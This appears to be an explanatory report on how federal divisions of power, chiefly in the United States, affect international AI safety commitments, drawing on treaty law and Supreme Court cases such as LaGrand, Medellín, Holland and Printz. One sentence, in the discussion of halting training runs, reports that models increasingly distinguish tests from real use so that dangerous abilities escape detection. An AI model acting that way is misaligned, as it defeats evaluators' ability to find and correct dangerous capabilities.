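# Federal systems and the credibility of international AI safety commitments

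## What makes an international AI promise credible, and where does federalism come in?

A federation is a country whose constitution divides lawmaking power between a national government and smaller constituent units. The United States, Australia and India call these units states, Canada calls them provinces, and Switzerland calls them cantons. All of them are states in the constitutional sense, whereas diplomats also use "state" to mean a whole country, such as France or Japan. Normally only the national government signs international agreements, so it may make a promise without controlling all the laws and officials needed to keep it.

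Federalism matters for international AI promises because US states, as well as the federal government, pass laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A federal promise about what those companies will do is therefore partly a promise about what states such as California or New York will do.

An international promise can be a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty is a written agreement between countries that is binding under international law, even if it is called a "convention" or a "protocol". After signing a treaty, most countries must still ratify it before they take on its obligations. Ratifying means formally consenting after getting whatever approval the country's constitution requires. Many treaties take effect only once a fixed number of countries have ratified them. A political commitment is a public international promise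 that is not legally binding, though a government that breaks one may lose trust or face retaliation.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example through inspections, exchanged data or satellite images. It is separate from legal force. A political commitment to do something that anyone could look up is easier to verify than a treaty that requires conduct no outsider could observe.

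### Power, will and checking

A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect the promiser to keep it. That reason depends on the promiser's power to carry out the commitment, its will to keep doing so, and others' ability to check whether it does.

If a government's power to keep a promise and its will to do so are independent, the chance that it performs is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose foreign officials put the chance that a government can deliver at 0.9, and the chance that it will still want to in five years at 0.5. They should expect performance 45% of the time, and perfect legal powers would raise that only to 50%. Checking compliance instead affects credibility by changing incentives. A government that expects others to catch it has more to lose by cheating, and one that expects its partners to get away with cheating has less reason to restrain itself.

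A federal division of powers can weaken each part of a promise's credibility, starting with the power to keep it. For example, a national government may promise that developers will report serious accidents, but the constitution leaves the subject to the states, and one state legislature refuses to pass the necessary law. The promise then fails in that state even if the national government was sincere. The effect depends on which state refuses, because there are few frontier developers and very large data centres. Refusal by a state that hosts several of them could leave the promise with little effect, while refusal by a state with none would change almost nothing.

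It is harder to blame federalism when a country loses the will to keep a promise. A newly elected government can drop its predecessor's promises in a unitary country as easily as in a federation. But a federation has more places where a reversal can start. A state legislature can repeal the law through which the country was meeting its obligation, or a governor can stop enforcing it, even while the national government still supports the commitment.

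Inspectors working under an international agreement have the national government's consent, but a state agency may hold the records they need, or state officials may refuse to help. If the inspection stalls, foreign governments cannot easily tell whether the national government was unable to remove the obstacle or welcomed it as a way to hide a violation.

States can also make a promise firmer. If state law already requires developers to do what the country has promised, the practice continues even if a new national government loses interest. To end it, that government would have to override the state law with a valid federal one, which lawyers call preemption, and that usually means a public fight. But the practice survives only in the states that require it, and other countries have no national government they can hold to it.

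The need for state support can also make a national promise better evidence that the government intends to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all governments sincerely intend to keep a certain promise. If signing takes no effort, every sincere government signs and so do 80% of the insincere ones, so about 56% of the governments that sign are sincere. If a national government must first win its states' consent, sincere governments might succeed 60% of the time and insincere ones, which have little reason to make the effort, 10% of the time. About 86% of the governments that sign would then be sincere, but four in ten sincere governments would never get to make the promise. The gain also disappears if a president can sign without the states' consent.

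Research on AI diplomacy has mostly overlooked the role of states within federations. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined bodies such as the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe up to mid-2025. He concluded that national governments keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and implementing non-binding commitments ("soft law"), even where companies and civil society groups take part. This is hard to dispute for negotiation, but for implementation it fits unitary countries better than federations, where a state may hold the power needed to carry out a commitment.

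### What countries have promised so far

Six international commitments on AI safety were in place or on offer in early December 2026. Only one is a treaty, and it had not taken effect by October.

The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where both the United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable systems. The declaration is a political commitment, and outsiders can check little of it because it records shared concerns and an intention to cooperate without requiring any country to do a particular thing by a particular date. One visible result is the *International AI Safety Report*, a shared body of evidence on AI risks that leaders at Bletchley asked for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second report with advice from experts nominated by more than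 30 countries and international organisations.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the promises came from companies, which undertook to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their most advanced models. These promises are voluntary, and outsiders can only partly check whether companies keep them. Anyone can see whether a framework exists, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, but it is far harder to see from outside whether a company follows its framework. They also note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. In a federation, the jurisdiction that does so can be a state.

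The treaty is European in origin but open to others. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications were still missing.

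Canada, Switzerland and the United States, all federations, have signed the convention but not ratified it. The convention contains a federal clause, which adjusts a federation's duties in matters its states control. The American position shows that a signature can be weak evidence of a government's will to follow through. The Biden administration signed on the opening day, but the Trump administration has since opposed global governance of AI, a change in which the states had no part.

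Even if it were in force, the convention would do little for verification. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints from commentators at the time of the signing that it lacked enforcement mechanisms. The convention also lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies, which train nearly all frontier models. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, and that the European Union will do so through its own AI Act. The database shows no declaration from the United States.

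On 26 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, neither of them binding. The two published versions nearly match, though the White House wrote of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, which it said both leaders had agreed to use, while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) kept to "AI". The larger difficulty is that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out. Without a definition, silence on the channel could mean that nothing has happened or that one side has chosen not to report it. Federalism matters before any report is made, because the federal government can pass on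 only what it knows, and developers will usually know about an incident first.

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 concerns the military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then made the much smaller promise that "no major military operation" would start without one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would require one country to look inside the other's command systems, which neither has offered to allow. Federalism affects this undertaking least, because the national government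 commands the armed forces and no state could block the agreement.

Britain's proposal is the newest. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be the main AI goal of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
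- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal has no agreed text, so it binds no one yet, and G20 agreements are usually political rather than legal commitments. It goes further on checking than the Bletchley Declaration did, but the experts would check companies, not whether governments were keeping their commitments. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, but The Next Web reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

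### A sample agreement

These texts are too loose to show exactly where a state could get in the way. The more specific one below is invented for illustration, and no government has proposed it. Each country that joined would promise to do four things.

- **(a) Notification:** tell the other parties about every training run above a set amount of computation.
- **(b) Inspection:** admit the agreement's inspectors to large data centres.
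- **(c) Incident reporting:** report serious AI incidents to the other parties within 72 hours.
- **(d) Halt:** stop a training run when the parties jointly find that it is dangerous.

A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Engineers measure its size by the number of arithmetic operations. Developers plan large runs in advance, so a government could require notice before one begins. Part (a) therefore requires little more than paperwork, but it is easy to evade by keeping quiet. Part (b) matters because inspectors at a data centre can compare the machines they find, and the work those machines have been doing, with what the country has declared.

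Part (c) comes closest to what governments are already discussing. Its 72-hour deadline is looser than the one in Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The hard part is agreeing on what counts as serious, which the US–China channel has left open. Until the parties settle that, a developer, a state regulator and a national ministry could each classify the same event differently and miss the deadline while they argued.

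Part (d) is the most demanding for a government, which would have to make a private company abandon an expensive project, possibly within days. It also depends on evidence that is getting harder to produce. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. The finding must also be joint, so any party could protect its own developer by declining to agree that the run was dangerous, regardless of what its states thought.

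## Does international law excuse a country when one of its states breaks a treaty?

International law does not normally excuse a country when one of its states breaks a treaty. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the country is responsible for what its states do, including states that opposed the treaty. But the rule may give other countries no more than a valid complaint. Germany and Mexico, for example, had valid complaints but failed to stop executions in Arizona and Texas.

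### The default rule

Much of the rule comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 treaty about how treaties work. Article 27 bars a country from citing its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". A constitution's division of powers is internal law, so a national government cannot excuse a breach by saying that the subject belongs to its states. Article 29 makes a treaty binding on each party "in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties intended otherwise. If the United States joined the sample agreement and the text did not mention states, the promise to admit inspectors would cover data centres in Texas as fully as those on federal land.

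Article 27 has one exception, in Article 46. A country can argue that its consent was invalid because whoever gave it broke a domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the breach must have been obvious to any other government acting normally and in good faith. This seldom helps a federation, because its national government usually has clear power to conclude the treaty and runs into difficulty only later, when it needs the states to carry it out.

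The United States has never ratified this convention, but Mulligan (2023) notes in *International Law and Agreements* that American courts and the executive branch generally treat it as reflecting customary law on many matters. Customary law consists of rules that bind countries because countries consistently follow them out of a sense of legal duty.

International law also treats the acts of any public body as the country's acts, whether the body belongs to the central government or to "a territorial unit". This rule is Article 4 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, where "state" means a country. The articles were written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The rule covers governors, state legislatures and state courts. According to the Commission's commentary, it also covers police forces that domestic law treats as independent of the government.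 The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply Article 4 as customary law.

The International Law Commission makes clear that failing to act can also be a breach. A state legislature that never passes a law the treaty requires can therefore put the whole country in violation. A private developer is not a public body, so its secret training run would not in itself be the country's act. The country would still be responsible for failing to report the run if it had promised to. These rules do not apply to political commitments such as the Bletchley Declaration.

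### Arizona, Texas and the right to a consul

The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires officials to tell arrested foreigners "without delay" that they may have their consulate notified. The consulate can then find them a lawyer or gather evidence in their home country. In the United States, state and local police make most arrests, so the federal government relies on officers it does not employ to keep this promise.

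Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers, killed a bank manager during a robbery in Arizona in 1982. Arizona officials did not tell them of their right to consular help, and a court sentenced both men to death. When the brothers later objected, American courts refused to consider the claim because of procedural default, a rule under which defendants usually lose claims they do not raise in time. The brothers had missed the deadline partly because officials had not told them of the right. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. On 2 March, the day before Walter's execution date, Germany sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between countries.

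The next day the ICJ ordered the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to keep Walter alive while the case went on. The order noted that the decision lay with Arizona's governor, who had to act in line with the country's international undertakings. The State Department sent the order to the governor without comment, and Arizona executed Walter the same day. The International Law Commission later cited *LaGrand* for the principle that a federal country is responsible for the acts of its states, adding that the principle is not limited to federal countries.

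In June 2001 the ICJ ruled by 14 votes to 1 that the United States had violated the consular convention, and by 13 to 2 that it had breached the emergency order. American lawyers had cited the shortage of time and the country's character as "a federal republic of divided powers". The majority was not persuaded, and noted that the government had not even asked the governor for a temporary delay.

Mexico brought a larger case, *Avena*, in which the ICJ found on 31 March 2004, again by 14 to 1, that American authorities had failed to inform 51 Mexicans sentenced to death by state courts of their consular rights. It held that the prisoners were entitled to "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, even where a state's default rule would normally prevent it, but let the United States choose the means. Oklahoma complied voluntarily. In May 2004 its governor commuted the death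 sentence of one of the 51, Osbaldo Torres, and cited the treaty as one reason.

President George W. Bush accepted that the country had to comply, and in a memorandum of 28 February 2005 he declared that the United States would do so "by having State courts give effect to the decision". But the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?* records that on 7 March the United States withdrew from the Optional Protocol, the side agreement that had allowed the ICJ to hear these complaints.

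José Ernesto Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls in Houston. He asked the Texas courts for the review that *Avena* and the memorandum seemed to guarantee. The state's highest criminal court refused in November 2006, holding that neither could override the state's limits on repeated petitions. He lost again in the U.S. Supreme Court, 6 to 3, in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008).

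No justice denied that the United States owed Mexico the review, but they disagreed about whether a court could make Texas provide it. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of the six justices who ruled for Texas, began by distinguishing self-executing treaties, which American courts can apply as soon as the country ratifies them, from treaties that need an act of Congress before they change domestic law. He read the Optional Protocol as giving the ICJ only the power to hear cases. The duty to obey its judgments came from the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply", and Roberts read those words as a promise that governments and legislatures would act later, not as an instruction to judges. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts also pointed out that 47 countries had joined the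 protocol, but nobody had identified one whose courts treated ICJ judgments as binding.

Roberts reasoned that only Congress can pass the legislation a treaty needs, so the president's memorandum could not take its place. The administration also relied on earlier cases in which the Court had allowed presidents to settle claims with foreign governments. Roberts limited those cases to agreements settling civil claims, and found no long-standing practice of presidents ordering state courts to reopen criminal judgments.

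Justice John Paul Stevens, the sixth vote, agreed that the Court could not enforce *Avena* but urged Texas to comply anyway, because the state's own failure had "ensnared the United States in the current controversy". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with Justices David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have enforced the judgment directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, he listed 70 treaties with similar dispute-settlement provisions whose effect in American courts might be in doubt because of the ruling.

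The secretary of state and the attorney general wrote to the governor of Texas asking for help, and in July 2008 the ICJ ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four others until they had received their review. Members of Congress introduced a bill to provide the review, but it did not pass. On 5 August the Supreme Court refused, by 5 votes to 4, to delay Medellín's execution, because it thought legislation was too unlikely to justify waiting. Texas executed him that night. In January 2009 the ICJ ruled unanimously that the United States had breached its order. Texas executed Humberto Leal García, another of the 51, in 2011.

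Federalism was only part of the cause. The Supreme Court held that Congress had to act first, not that Texas had a constitutional right to refuse, and it remarked that Congress was capable of implementing even complicated treaties. A unitary country can meet the same obstacle if its courts, like Britain's, will not apply a treaty without a statute. Federalism added a separate authority, with its own courts and execution dates, that could go ahead while Congress did nothing. In the terms used earlier for credibility, the president had the will to keep the promise but lacked the power, and Congress did not have the will to act.

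### Three ways to write the treaty

Negotiators who expect this problem can leave the treaty silent about federations, add a federal clause, or specify that the treaty covers every part of a federation.

A treaty that makes no exception for federal countries binds them in every state. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations makes no such exception, so the United States had no legal defense when Arizona and Texas failed to meet its obligations to Germany and Mexico. A government that doubts its power over its states may refuse to join a treaty on those terms.

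A federal clause changes a country's duties under a treaty. In a common form, found in the 1951 Refugee Convention and the 1972 World Heritage Convention, the national government takes on full duties in matters it controls. In matters its states control, it only has to pass the treaty's provisions to them with a recommendation. The International Law Commission treats such a clause as an exception to the general rule on responsibility. The exception applies only between the parties to that treaty and only in the matters the clause covers. A federal clause in an AI agreement would therefore not excuse the United States for breaching the consular convention, or any later AI agreement that lacks such a clause.

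The clearest example of the opposite approach is Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which extends the covenant to "all parts of federal States without any limitations or exceptions". Legally this adds little to the default rule, which already covers the whole territory, but it rules out any argument that the parties meant to hold federations to a looser standard. In the *Toonen* case, a UN committee later found Australia in breach over a Tasmanian law. But the wording did not give national governments new powers at home. When the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, it added an understanding that state and local governments would carry out the parts within their jurisdiction, and that the federal government would take steps suited to the federal system to help bring this about. The Senate also declared the covenant's main articles not self-executing,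 so a prisoner relying on them would face the same obstacle as Medellín.

### The federal clause in the AI convention

Article 33, the federal clause of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lets a federal country reserve the right to take on the convention's obligations in a way "consistent with its fundamental principles" on relations between the federal government and the states. The convention must still apply to the federal government. If a provision falls under the jurisdiction of states that the constitution does not require to legislate, the federal government must tell them about it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

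Article 33 requires much less of a federal government than the ICJ did in *LaGrand*. The United States breached the court's order partly because it sent the text to Arizona's governor without expressing any support for it. Under Article 33, sending a state the treaty text, endorsing it and offering some encouragement would meet nearly all of the federal government's duty on matters within that state's jurisdiction.

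Only federal countries may use the provision, and Article 34 requires them to make the reservation when they sign or ratify. The convention allows no other reservations. Article 32 lets a country specify the territories to which the convention applies, but a federation cannot use it to reach the same result by excluding inconvenient states. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes excluding part of a country without a valid reason as incompatible with the convention's purpose.

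Nobody had used Article 33 by October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed no declaration about a federal division of powers. The United States, Canada, Switzerland, and Bosnia and Herzegovina (which consists largely of two self-governing entities) all signed without the reservation. This is weak evidence about their intentions, because they can still make it when they ratify.

### What the clause costs the other parties

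The main argument for a federal clause is that it lets more countries join a treaty. The Council of Europe gives this as the reason for Article 33, since some federal governments lack the constitutional power to fulfil every obligation. The clause may also make promises more honest. A government that promises only what it can deliver is easier to believe than one that promises everything and then cannot get a state to comply.

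The drawback of Article 33 is that the other parties cannot tell how much they have been promised. A country using it does not have to list the provisions or states affected. The explanatory report requires any variation to rest on the constitution or on other "fundamental principles and practices" concerning the division of powers. The word "practices" leaves room for argument over matters that a national government could regulate but has traditionally left to its states. Whether those matters qualify would depend on the federation's domestic law, which its courts can reinterpret after other countries have joined.

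A federal clause would also take a remedy away from partners. Suppose a state turned inspectors away from a data centre under the sample agreement. Without a federal clause, the country would be in breach, and a serious enough breach would entitle its partners to suspend their own inspections in return. With the clause, there might be no breach. The law of treaties lets other parties rely on a reservation against the country that made it, but this would not help a unitary country such as France, which has no state matters to exempt.

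Whether the clause is worth including for the sake of wider membership depends on how much it excludes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a federation has a 30% chance of joining the sample agreement without the clause and a 70% chance with it, but that the clause would exclude half of its large data centres. The expected share of those data centres with a duty to admit inspectors is then 30% without the clause and 35% with it. If the clause excluded 60% of them, the expected share with it would fall to 28%, and the clause would no longer be worth having. The 35% is generous, since developers could move sensitive work to the excluded states. The 30% may also be generous, because a legal duty covering Texas did not prevent Medellín's execution.

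A federal reservation to the AI convention would probably matter less, because the convention already excludes much of what frontier developers do. It does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also does not cover national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities protecting its national security. The convention contains almost nothing like the sample agreement's promises to report and halt training runs.

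Some treaties have better federal clauses than Article 33 of the AI convention. The Council of Europe's own Convention on Cybercrime (2001) has one, but a country that invokes it may not use it to "exclude or substantially diminish" its duty to adopt the required criminal laws. The United States made that reservation when it ratified in 2006. Article 33 contains no such minimum. The 1980 UN convention on the international sale of goods lets a country with several legal systems declare which of its territorial units the treaty covers. Canada joined for most of its provinces and added the others later. Such a list leaves gaps, but the other parties can see them before they sign. In an AI treaty, they could check whether the list included the states that host the main developers and data centres.

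How much a federal clause would excuse the United States would also depend on how far Congress's powers reach. If Congress can regulate frontier developers directly, the federal government would struggle to argue that the Constitution leaves their regulation to the states, and the clause would excuse little.

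## Can Washington bind the states to an AI agreement?

Congress could impose an international AI agreement on developers in every state and override conflicting state laws, but it could not order state police or agencies to help carry out the agreement. A president acting without Congress could sign an agreement and direct federal officials, but probably could not override an ordinary state AI law.

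### How federal law displaces state law

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, valid federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". Under this Supremacy Clause, a treaty can override inconsistent state law just as a statute can (Center for the Study of Federalism, *Missouri v. Holland*, 2006), and state judges have to apply the treaty.

Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, or by regulating a subject so completely that it leaves the states no room. Even if Congress does neither, federal law still overrides a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. A state law that merely adds a duty often survives. For example, if Congress made developers notify a federal agency of large training runs, a state could normally require them to send it a copy of the notice.

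Suppose, though, that a state barred data centres from admitting anyone who works for a foreign government or an international body. This visitor ban would contradict part (b) of the sample agreement, which promises to admit inspectors. Whether the ban was invalid would depend on what kind of federal law it contradicted.

### The power over commerce

Congress can legislate only on subjects that the Constitution gives it. For AI, the obvious one is commerce, which Congress may regulate "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". Warshawsky (2024), in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power*, describes how the Supreme Court widened this power in the first half of the twentieth century to cover activities that affect the national market only when added together. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), for example, the Court let Congress limit the wheat that a farmer grew largely for his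 own use, because many farmers doing the same would have moved the national price.

The commerce power has limits. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools because it did not consider that an economic activity. In 2012 it held that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, because the power covers only people already engaged in commerce.

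Frontier training falls well within those limits. A developer buys chips made abroad, pays for buildings and electricity, and sells access to its model in every state. The sample agreement's duties to notify, admit inspectors and report incidents would put conditions on that business. Congress can also ban a trade outright, as the Court accepted for interstate lottery tickets in 1903, so it could authorize an order to halt a training run. Congress could therefore pass a statute carrying out the agreement without relying on a treaty for its authority.

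The doubtful cases are small and local. Suppose the agreement also required each country to punish anyone who used AI to injure another person. If a man used a downloaded model to torment his neighbour, his conduct might have little to do with commerce and be something states ordinarily prosecute. Congress might need to rely on the treaty power in a case like his.

### Missouri's birds and Carol Bond's chemicals

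*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) is the leading Supreme Court case on how far a treaty can extend Congress's powers. Congress passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, but federal trial courts struck it down on the theory that the birds belonged to the states. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the same birds through closed hunting seasons. Congress then passed a new law to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued Holland, the federal game warden enforcing the new law, and argued that a treaty could not give Congress a power it otherwise lacked.

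Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for seven of the nine justices, rejected the argument. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, but the power to make treaties is a federal one. Holmes reasoned that if the bird treaty was valid, so was the statute, because Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers.

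The remaining question was whether the treaty was valid. Holmes found that it broke no express prohibition in the Constitution and served a national interest "of very nearly the first magnitude", which the United States could protect only together with another country. He thought Missouri's claim to own the birds was weak, since a bird in Missouri today might be a thousand miles away in a week. He said the treaty power had limits but did not specify them.

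Missouri's lawyers had warned that the president and Senate could use treaties to take over state rules on inspection, health and even elections. That worry persisted, and according to Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power*, the ruling and Holmes's broad language led to a failed attempt in the 1950s to amend the Constitution. One version failed in the Senate by a single vote in 1954.

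The Court had a chance to set the missing limits in 2014. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, had learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*, and the woman once suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty the United States signed in 1993, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison. She argued that the statute intruded on the states' power to punish local crimes.

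All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction, but only three did so on constitutional grounds. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the other six, held that the statute did not cover what Bond had done, so *Holland* still stands. He wrote that the Court could demand "a clear indication" that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes before reading a federal law to intrude on state criminal law. He found none and reasoned that a treaty about chemical warfare did not require the federal government to police domestic disputes.

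*Bond* affects how Congress would have to write an AI statute. Part (c) of the sample agreement covers "serious AI incidents". If Congress copied that phrase into a criminal law without defining it, a court could follow *Bond* and read the law as excluding a malfunction at a single school or clinic. Other countries would then receive fewer reports than they expected. Congress could prevent this by listing the events and the kinds of organisation the reporting duty covers.

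### Should *Holland* survive?

Justice Antonin Scalia, in an opinion that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, would have rejected the central step in Holmes's argument. Scalia argued that because the Constitution gives the president and Senate the power to *make* treaties, Congress may pass laws necessary and proper for making them, such as a law to pay negotiators. To carry out an existing treaty, however, Congress must find authority among its other powers. He noted that under *Holland* Congress could revive the ban on guns near schools if the president made a treaty with Latvia on the subject. Rosenkranz's (2014) paper *Bond v. United States* calls this opinion a masterpiece and urges the Court to overrule *Holland*.

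Warshawsky accepts that the Latvia example is a real problem but thinks Scalia's solution would leave the treaty power with little force. The United States may have no domestic reason to regulate something but still want to do so because its adversaries will accept the same rule only in return. His example is toxic chemicals. The sample agreement works the same way, since Washington might accept a power to halt American training runs only to obtain one over Chinese runs. He proposes that courts ask whether a problem really is international instead of whether its subject traditionally belongs to the states.

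Justice Samuel Alito took a similar position. He would have limited treaties to "matters of legitimate international concern", and thought a treaty requiring the United States to prosecute Bond would go too far. A treaty on frontier AI would pass his test far more easily, because no country can control the danger from another country's models by regulating its own developers.

The argument has had little practical effect. Opinio Juris' *Bond v. United States and the Non-Use of the Treaty Power* (2013) found no case, except perhaps Bond's, in which the federal government had used a treaty to do something beyond its other powers. After the Court decided *Bond*, defenders of *Holland* noted in Just Security that no theory for limiting the treaty power had won more than three votes. At least three of the six justices in Roberts's majority have since left the Court, so that count is a poor guide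 to a future case. But even if the Court overruled *Holland*, the notification, inspection, reporting and halt rules could all rest on the commerce power. Only duties that reached into local life would be at risk.

### What Congress cannot order the states to do

The bird law relied on federal game wardens. A federal law that requires state officers to carry it out is unconstitutional, however good its purpose. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, challenged a gun-control law. Until a national computer system was ready, the law required local police chiefs and sheriffs to make a reasonable effort to check handgun buyers' backgrounds within five business days. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement, 5 to 4.

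Scalia wrote for the majority that the Constitution's framers had designed a federal government that would act on people directly, not through the states. If Congress could enlist the police of 50 states free of charge, its power would grow enormously, and the president would lose control of law enforcement to thousands of local officials. The majority also refused to weigh the federal programme's importance against the burden on the sheriffs, so an argument that AI inspections were vital and took little police time would fail.

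State legislatures have the same protection. The Supreme Court had already held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress could not make states choose between regulating radioactive waste to federal standards and taking ownership of it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) concerned a 1992 federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to legalise. The federal government argued that telling a state not to pass a law was different from ordering it to pass one. The Court called that distinction empty and struck the law down.

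*Murphy* also limits how Congress can preempt state AI laws that conflict with an agreement. Valid preemption has to regulate private actors, and the betting law gave them neither rights nor duties. A federal statute that only told state legislatures to leave AI alone would be open to the same objection. Congress would have a stronger case if it gave developers a federal right to operate under stated federal rules, because that right would preempt state laws that interfered with it.

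Under the sample agreement, Congress could require a developer in Texas to open its data centre to inspectors, send federal officers with them and fine the company if it refused. It could not make the county sheriff escort the inspectors or make the state's electricity regulator check how much power the site used. Texas could refuse to help but could not obstruct the inspections, so the visitor ban would be invalid, and a federal court could order state officials who blocked the gate to stop.

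Some federal duties on states remain possible. State judges must apply federal law in cases that properly come before them, as *Printz* recognises. Congress can also apply general rules to states that do the same things as private companies, so a state university that trained a very large model could have to report it like anyone else. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the *Printz* majority, noted that the Court had not decided whether Congress could require state agencies simply to hand over information. It is therefore unclear whether federal law could require a state hospital regulator to pass on reports of AI accidents.

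The Court has never decided whether a treaty could let Congress issue orders that *Printz* forbids in an ordinary statute. *Holland* offers little support for this, since Holmes described the bird treaty as one that federal officers would carry out.

### Paying the states to help

Congress may still pay states to do what it cannot order them to do. The commandeering cases leave it ample room to encourage states but little to coerce them, as Caminker puts it in *New York v. United States*. The leading example is a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld it in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), partly because the sum was small. It said conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and the pressure must not amount to compulsion.

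In 2012 the Court ruled for the first time that a funding condition amounted to compulsion. Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's existing money for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, if the state refused to expand it. That money made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget. Congress could therefore offer grants to state agencies that helped with AI inspections, or reduce a related grant to those that refused, but it could not threaten a state's health funding to force it to help. The president has even less freedom, because Congress controls spending and the executive branch cannot add conditions that Congress never authorised.

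Congress can also try to persuade states to take part by letting them run their own programmes to federal standards and sending in federal regulators if they decline. The Court approved this approach in 1981 in a case about strip mining. A state that wanted to keep some say over its data centres would have a reason to take part.

These offers cannot guarantee a foreign partner anything, since a state may refuse the money or stop taking it after an election. A federal inspectorate would be more dependable. The background checks in *Printz* were needed wherever a dealer sold a handgun, but there are few enough very large data centres for federal staff to visit them.

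### Can a president displace a state AI law alone?

The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down state laws because they interfered with foreign policy. Three of its decisions bear on whether a president could use an international understanding on AI to override a state, and they rest on quite different grounds.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), a state law conflicted with an act of Congress. Massachusetts had restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift as Burma's government changed its behaviour. The Court unanimously held that the state's law had to give way, because a permanent state boycott deprived the president of a bargaining tool that Congress had supplied. *Crosby* would help a president whose AI diplomacy rested on a similar statute,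 but it would be much less useful to a president without one.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) comes closer. California required insurers to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs claim payment. President Bill Clinton had meanwhile agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims and that the US government would encourage states to respect that arrangement. The agreement did not forbid California's law, but the Court struck the law down, 5 to 4, because the state's pressure on insurers conflicted with the president's choice to seek cooperation. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that no agreement dealt with disclosure and that the Court was relying on statements by officials below cabinet rank.

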